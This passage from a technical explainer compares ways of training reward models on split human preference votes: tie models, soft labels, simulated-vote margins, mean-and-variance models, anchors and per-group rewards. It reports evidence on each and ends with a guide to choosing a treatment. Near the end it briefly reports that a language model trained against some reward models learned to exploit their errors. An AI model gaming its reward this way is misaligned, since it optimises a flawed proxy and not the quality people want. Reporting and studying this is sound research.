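The developer also has to choose how often equally good responses should tie. Chen and colleagues assumed half the time. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, uses a setting that implies two thirds under Rao and Kupper's formula. Ties are rarer on Arena, where models that people like almost equally tie a median of about 21% of the time. That rate would put α at 0.43 instead of the 1.1 that Chen and colleagues used, but it describes pairs of models, so a developer should estimate α from ties on individual comparisons. Arena does support the basic assumption that closely matched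 responses tie more often. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a correlation of −0.575 between how often two models tie and how far apart they are in people's votes.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves that leaving out the tie option shrinks the learned gaps, if Rao and Kupper's model is right and raters who would have declared a tie choose at random. With α at 1.1, a Bradley-Terry model would learn a true gap of 1 as 0.77. Liu and colleagues call this a bias and correct it with an adjustment that works like a margin, but the smaller gap predicts the forced-choice votes exactly. It is an error only if the developer wants the gap on Rao and Kupper's scale. Correcting it would also make reinforcement learning push the model harder toward the favored response.

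Liu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning with ties worked better than fine-tuning without them. They acknowledge as their main limitation that language models supplied the ties.

The method treats a pair as a likely tie if the average score gap across ten reward models is close to zero, but two of the paper's examples show where this fails. In one, a user wants an outdoor running routine, and the responses ask "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" In the other, a user asks about *Oliver Twist*, and one response lists several themes while the other discusses poverty and homelessness. Readers may have no preference between the running responses but firm and opposite preferences about the *Oliver Twist* ones.

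If α is the same for every comparison, the model predicts the same share of ties whenever the gap is zero. It therefore can't represent both the dinner question, where people split evenly and few declare a tie, and the Canberra question, where nearly everyone declares one. A developer could try having the network predict α separately for each comparison. Without that change, tie models are best for near-identical responses.

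### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the single winner with the observed preference share, p. The loss is the average over votes defined in the first section, and it is lowest when the reward model predicts p exactly. Training on each rater's vote as a separate example gives the same loss, except for the weight of each comparison.

Soft labels require no assumption about why people split. They suit prompts with several valid answers when one model has to serve everyone. If raters choose at random between near-identical responses, soft labels also give those responses a gap near zero. One person's inconsistent choices can be usable too. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater picks A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on this as a weak preference.

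The best direct comparison with majority labels comes from Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained Bradley-Terry models based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested them on PPE-P, the human-preference part of the benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

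After training on MultiPref, the majority-label model scored 0.295, worse than always predicting 50%, and the soft-label model scored 0.236. With HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, soft labels improved the score from 0.285 to 0.267, which was still worse than always predicting 50%. On RewardBench, where one response is supposed to be clearly better, soft labels lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 71.7% with MultiPref but raised it from 77.7% to 79.4% with HelpSteer3.

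Soft labels also need enough votes, since three or four raters give only a rough estimate of the share who prefer each response. Even with enough votes, soft labels don't guarantee that a reward model will recognize divisive comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues trained on every rater's vote, their models became less confident about both agreed and contested comparisons.

### Margins from simulated votes

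Most preference datasets have only one vote per comparison, so there is no share to use as a soft label. Padmakumar and colleagues tried to fill the gap with simulated votes. They asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge every training comparison ten times and calculated a margin from the answers:

m = |votes for A − 5| / 5.

The margin is 1 if all ten votes agree, 0.4 for a 7:3 split and 0 for an even one. They then subtracted it inside the sigmoid:

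loss = −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

The human vote still decides which response counts as chosen, and the margin only changes how far apart the scores should be. Padmakumar and colleagues took the idea of a margin from Meta's Llama 2, whose developers based it on how strongly raters said they preferred the winner.

The table compares the reward model from the first experiment with one that Padmakumar and colleagues trained using the margin.

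| Comparisons | Correlation, original → margin | Mean absolute error, original → margin |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | 0.572 → 0.626 | 0.263 → 0.234 |
| Several valid answers, unseen datasets only | 0.251 → 0.384 | 0.281 → 0.244 |
| One correct answer | 0.802 → 0.799 | 0.163 → 0.158 |
| Near-identical responses | 0.631 → 0.652 | 0.176 → 0.160 |
| Distinguishable responses | 0.640 → 0.686 | 0.244 → 0.219 |

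The model improved on prompts with several valid answers, especially in unseen datasets, and barely changed on prompts with one correct answer. It improved less on near-identical responses than on distinguishable ones, so the margin shows little sign of solving a problem specific to near-identical responses. All these changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the correlations. For example, the interval around 0.572 extends 0.12 above it, more than twice the improvement of 0.054.

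The experiment also lacks an important control. The original model was the one OpenAssistant had released, while Padmakumar and colleagues trained the new one themselves and chose its learning rate on validation data. To show that the margin caused the improvement, they would need to repeat their own training with every margin set to zero.

### What the margin does to the gap

It's easy to compare the margin with a soft label if we imagine many votes on one comparison. Suppose a share p of them go to A and the simulated votes split in the same proportion. The average loss with the margin is

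−p ln sigmoid(d − m) − (1 − p) ln sigmoid(−d − m),

and it is lowest where

p × sigmoid(m − d) = (1 − p) × sigmoid(m + d).

Solving this for d gives the following predictions.

| True share for A | Margin | Gap and prediction, soft label | Gap and prediction, margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0, 50% | 0, 50% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.41, 60% | 0.45, 61% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.85, 70% | 1.04, 74% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.39, 80% | 1.81, 86% |
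| 90% | 0.8 | 2.20, 90% | 2.91, 95% |

A reward model trained on soft labels learns the true share of raters who prefer each response, while one trained with a margin overstates every majority. Padmakumar and colleagues call their margin method regularization, which usually suggests restraining a model, but the margin never pushes the model toward a smaller gap between the two responses' scores than the ordinary loss does.

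If a comparison has only one human vote and its simulated votes split evenly, the margin is zero and the loss is the ordinary one. Training still pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, with no limit. It pushes harder when the simulated votes agree. At a score gap of 0, the strength of the push is 0.50 without a margin and 0.73 with a margin of 1. The method can make contested comparisons less influential relative to agreed ones, but it doesn't pull their score gap back to zero, as a soft label of 0.5 would.

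The absolute value in the formula also causes a problem. If the human rater chose A but Llama chose B all ten times, the margin is still 1, the same as if they had completely agreed, and training pushes especially hard toward A. A developer could avoid this by setting the margin to zero whenever the simulated majority contradicts the human vote, or by using a weighted average of the human vote and the simulated share as a soft label.

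### Can one model's answers represent a population?

Simulated votes are useful only if the model is uncertain about the same comparisons that divide people. Padmakumar and colleagues asked Llama to identify "the better answer", favoring factually correct answers to questions and helpful, harmless replies in conversations. They didn't ask it to imagine different raters, so the variation in its votes came from random sampling, which reflects the model's uncertainty rather than differences in taste.

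Padmakumar and colleagues' top-p setting of 0.9 also removed some of that variation, because it limits the model to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If Llama gives A a probability of 92%, it never answers B, and the simulated vote is unanimous. Ten samples are also too few to measure an even split well. If Llama gives each response a probability of 50%, the average margin is about 0.25, and the margin is zero only a quarter of the time.

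A single model's uncertainty seems to be a poor guide to human disagreement. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of a model's judgments with the spread of human ones. On 961 items from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, there was no correlation when Llama-3.1-8B chose between two responses, and a weak one in every other setting. The Llama setting was the closest to Padmakumar and colleagues' method, though they used a larger model. On 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, the correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and for verbosity, which was the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' samples.

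*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests whether a model agrees with a group of raters at least as well as a member of the group does. A model is less likely to pass when the raters disagree. Inconsistent raters make the test noisier, so this is weaker evidence against simulated votes than it seems.

Panels of different models may work better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with each other much more on texts that divided human annotators. The models and annotators were labeling texts according to a codebook, so the result may not apply to preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev studied preferences and found almost no overlap between the comparisons that divided models and those that divided people, but their models were small. Before using any simulated panel, a developer should collect several human votes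 on each of a few hundred comparisons and check whether the panel's splits predict the human ones.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

A reward model that gives each response a single score can represent an even split only by giving both responses the same score. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each response. The mean, μ, is the average reward across raters, and the standard deviation, σ, measures how much raters differ.

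When a rater compares A and B, the model treats the difference between the two rewards as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one from 1.5 upward as a significant preference for A. Negative differences favor B in the same way. Training adjusts the means and variances so that the predicted share of each answer matches its share among the raters' answers.

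Suppose both responses have the same mean and ρ is 0. If each has a standard deviation of 2, the model predicts that 14% of raters will declare a tie and 60% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses. If each has a standard deviation of 0.3, it predicts 76% ties and almost no significant preferences. So the model can predict different votes on the dinner question and the Canberra question, even though the average gap is zero in both.

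The correlation term, ρ, accounts for responses that resemble each other. A vegetarian will like two versions of a lentil curry recipe, and a keen meat-eater may dislike both. They disagree about each recipe but not about which of the two is better. Zhang and colleagues therefore set ρ to the share of raters who declared a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. With standard deviations of 2, raising ρ from 0 to 0.95 increases the predicted share of ties from 14% to 57%.

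Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test that single-score models had failed. The test uses AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a divisive comparison gets a higher disagreement score than one on which raters agreed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
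|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score models | 0.40 to 0.49 | 0.48 to 0.49 | 64% to 66% | 67% to 68% |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53% | 57% |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66% | 68% |
| Five-class model | not tested | 0.648 | not tested | 66% |

The earlier mean-and-variance model ignored ties and the strength of preferences, and it treated the two rewards as independent. The five-class model predicts how likely raters are to give a response each score from 1 to 5. Its measure of disagreement multiplies the probabilities of a 1 and a 5, so it is high when some people love a response and others hate it.

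The models improve on single scores but would still make poor filters. If disagreement scores were normally distributed with equal spread for agreed and divisive comparisons, a filter with an AUROC of 0.615 that removed 10% of the agreed comparisons would remove only about 19% of the divisive ones.

Zhang and colleagues' disagreement score also omits ρ, because a new comparison has no votes to calculate it from. The score subtracts a multiple of σ_A + σ_B from the difference between the means, and a low result signals disagreement. Two versions of a divisive recipe could therefore be mistaken for a comparison that divides raters. More generally, separate distributions for two responses don't show whether the same people like both. If half of raters give curry a 5 and chicken a 1, and the other half do the reverse, the distributions are the same as for two curry recipes that one half of raters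 give a 5 and the other half give a 1. A developer could address this by estimating ρ from a measure of how similar the responses are.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also predicts a distribution over a fixed set of ratings for each response. The probability that A beats B is then

P(A beats B) = Σ P(A gets rating s) × P(B gets a rating below s),

where the sum runs over all ratings s. The paper argues that such a distribution can have several peaks and so capture disagreement among raters. But its own analysis shows that training on comparisons moves the chosen response toward the top rating and the rejected one toward the bottom, which gives the model no clear reason to form separate peaks for separate groups. The headline results are accuracies, which don't test the claim about disagreement. The method's best average over four benchmarks was 74.2%, against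 68.6% for a Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek. On PPE-P, however, the DeepSeek model scored 68.3%, and no version of the new method exceeded 65.3%.

### Anchors for the variance

Fang and colleagues argue that comparisons alone aren't enough to learn a mean and a variance. They use a model like Zhang and colleagues' but without a correlation term. The probability that A wins is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

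where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a constant to every mean changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number.

The proof is correct, but it leaves open whether comparisons can reveal which responses divide people, because neither change affects which of two responses has the larger standard deviation. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed level either, and Zhang and colleagues' intervals for ties and slight preferences already fix the scale. In practice, estimation is harder than the proof suggests, because a prompt with two responses has only one vote share from which to estimate two means and two standard deviations. Even with the level and scale fixed, a prompt needs at least four responses, all compared with each other, to have as many vote shares as unknowns.

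Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, to each response. One records whether the response is better than a low threshold, and the other whether it is better than a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people put a response above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, its mean score is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. With 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

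In the experiments, the anchors came from another reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges. The table shows results for the version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Training data and model | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, mean and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref, mean and variance with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 0.239 |
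| HelpSteer3, soft labels | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, mean and variance | 78.7% | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3, mean and variance with anchors | 83.8% | 61.4% | 0.246 |

Anchors raised accuracy considerably on RewardBench but made much less difference on the human votes in PPE-P. With MultiPref, ordinary soft labels did slightly better on both PPE-P measures.

The RewardBench gains may also have little to do with variance. A stronger model supplied the anchors, so the reward model received extra information about which responses are good. Fang and colleagues didn't test a single-score model with the same information. Each response's anchors came from one overall score, so they contained no direct information about how people differ.

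Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a small language model, and judged its quality with another reward model, UltraRM-13b. The anchored reward models gave good results throughout, but those trained with majority labels, or with variance but no anchors, soon gave worse results because the language model learned to exploit their errors. In a separate test, Fang and colleagues chose among several responses by the estimated reward at a low percentile of raters, which penalizes high-variance responses. This raised the scores UltraRM gave. But if the variance reflects taste, the penalty would favor bland answers over ones that some people love, so the result needs checking with human raters.

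### Separate rewards for groups or individuals

If people want different answers, a developer can also give up on a single reward. For a rater or group u, the model becomes

P(u prefers A) = sigmoid(r_u(A) − r_u(B)).

Suppose there are equal numbers of vegetarians and meat-eaters, and 90% of the vegetarians choose the curry while 90% of the meat-eaters choose the chicken. If one reward is fitted to everyone's votes, the best-fitting gap between the two dishes is zero. Fitting a separate reward to each group gives a gap of 2.2 in favor of the dish that group prefers. Fang and colleagues describe methods that learn separate rewards from demographic data, group membership or information about individual users.

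Personalized rewards are the most natural treatment for stable disagreement, but they work only if the finished system knows something about the user. They are also the easiest treatment to misuse when raters have no preference. A rater who guesses on ten choices between a long and a short response has an 11% chance of picking the same length at least eight times, and a personalized reward fitted to those choices would reflect a taste the rater doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on personalized rewards used simulated disagreements, so its good results don't show that the methods can learn real people's tastes.

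Before training group rewards, a developer can check whether groups with different tastes exist. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences about AI-generated graphics, uses majority cycles as one of three tests. A cycle occurs when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles should be rarer than under random voting if raters share a weak common ranking, and more common if they belong to factions with unrelated rankings. The test can miss a split between only two factions, because if each ranks the responses consistently, the larger one wins every vote and there are no cycles. The developer can check more directly by testing whether group rewards predict votes held back from training.

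### Choosing a treatment

The right treatment for a split vote depends on its cause, which repeated questions and tie options can help identify. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that an answer with no preference behind it needs a different treatment from one that depends on how the question is framed. This is their reply to the objection that a sufficiently detailed noise model could handle every cause at once. Their argument seems right, because a better noise model can't supply missing context or determine whether a developer should personalize.

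When people may be unable to tell two responses apart, it can help to test that separately from preference. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) measures both whether listeners can distinguish two processed recordings and whether they prefer one. According to the paper, researchers still debate the effects of a "no preference" option, and the ISO standard for such tests recommends against it.

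If the cause of a split is still unknown, the safest choice is to keep every vote and train on soft labels, which at least avoids treating a split vote as a consensus. If each comparison has only one vote, the developer should pay for more human votes on a sample of comparisons before relying on simulated votes.

| Likely cause of the split | Treatment | Check that would show the treatment was wrong |
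|---|---|---|
| Stable disagreement | Use soft labels if everyone must get the same model, or separate rewards if the system can know the user's preferences | Raters contradict themselves about as often as each other, or separate rewards predict new votes no better than a shared one |
| No preference | Record ties and train with a tie model, or drop near-identical pairs before DPO | Raters who declared a tie keep choosing the same response when they have to pick one |
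| Rater error | Have better-informed or more careful raters judge the comparison again, and replace the faulty votes | The new raters understand both responses and still split |
| Unclear prompt | Add the missing context and collect new votes, or train the model to ask or to cover both meanings | Raters who see the same added context split as much as before |
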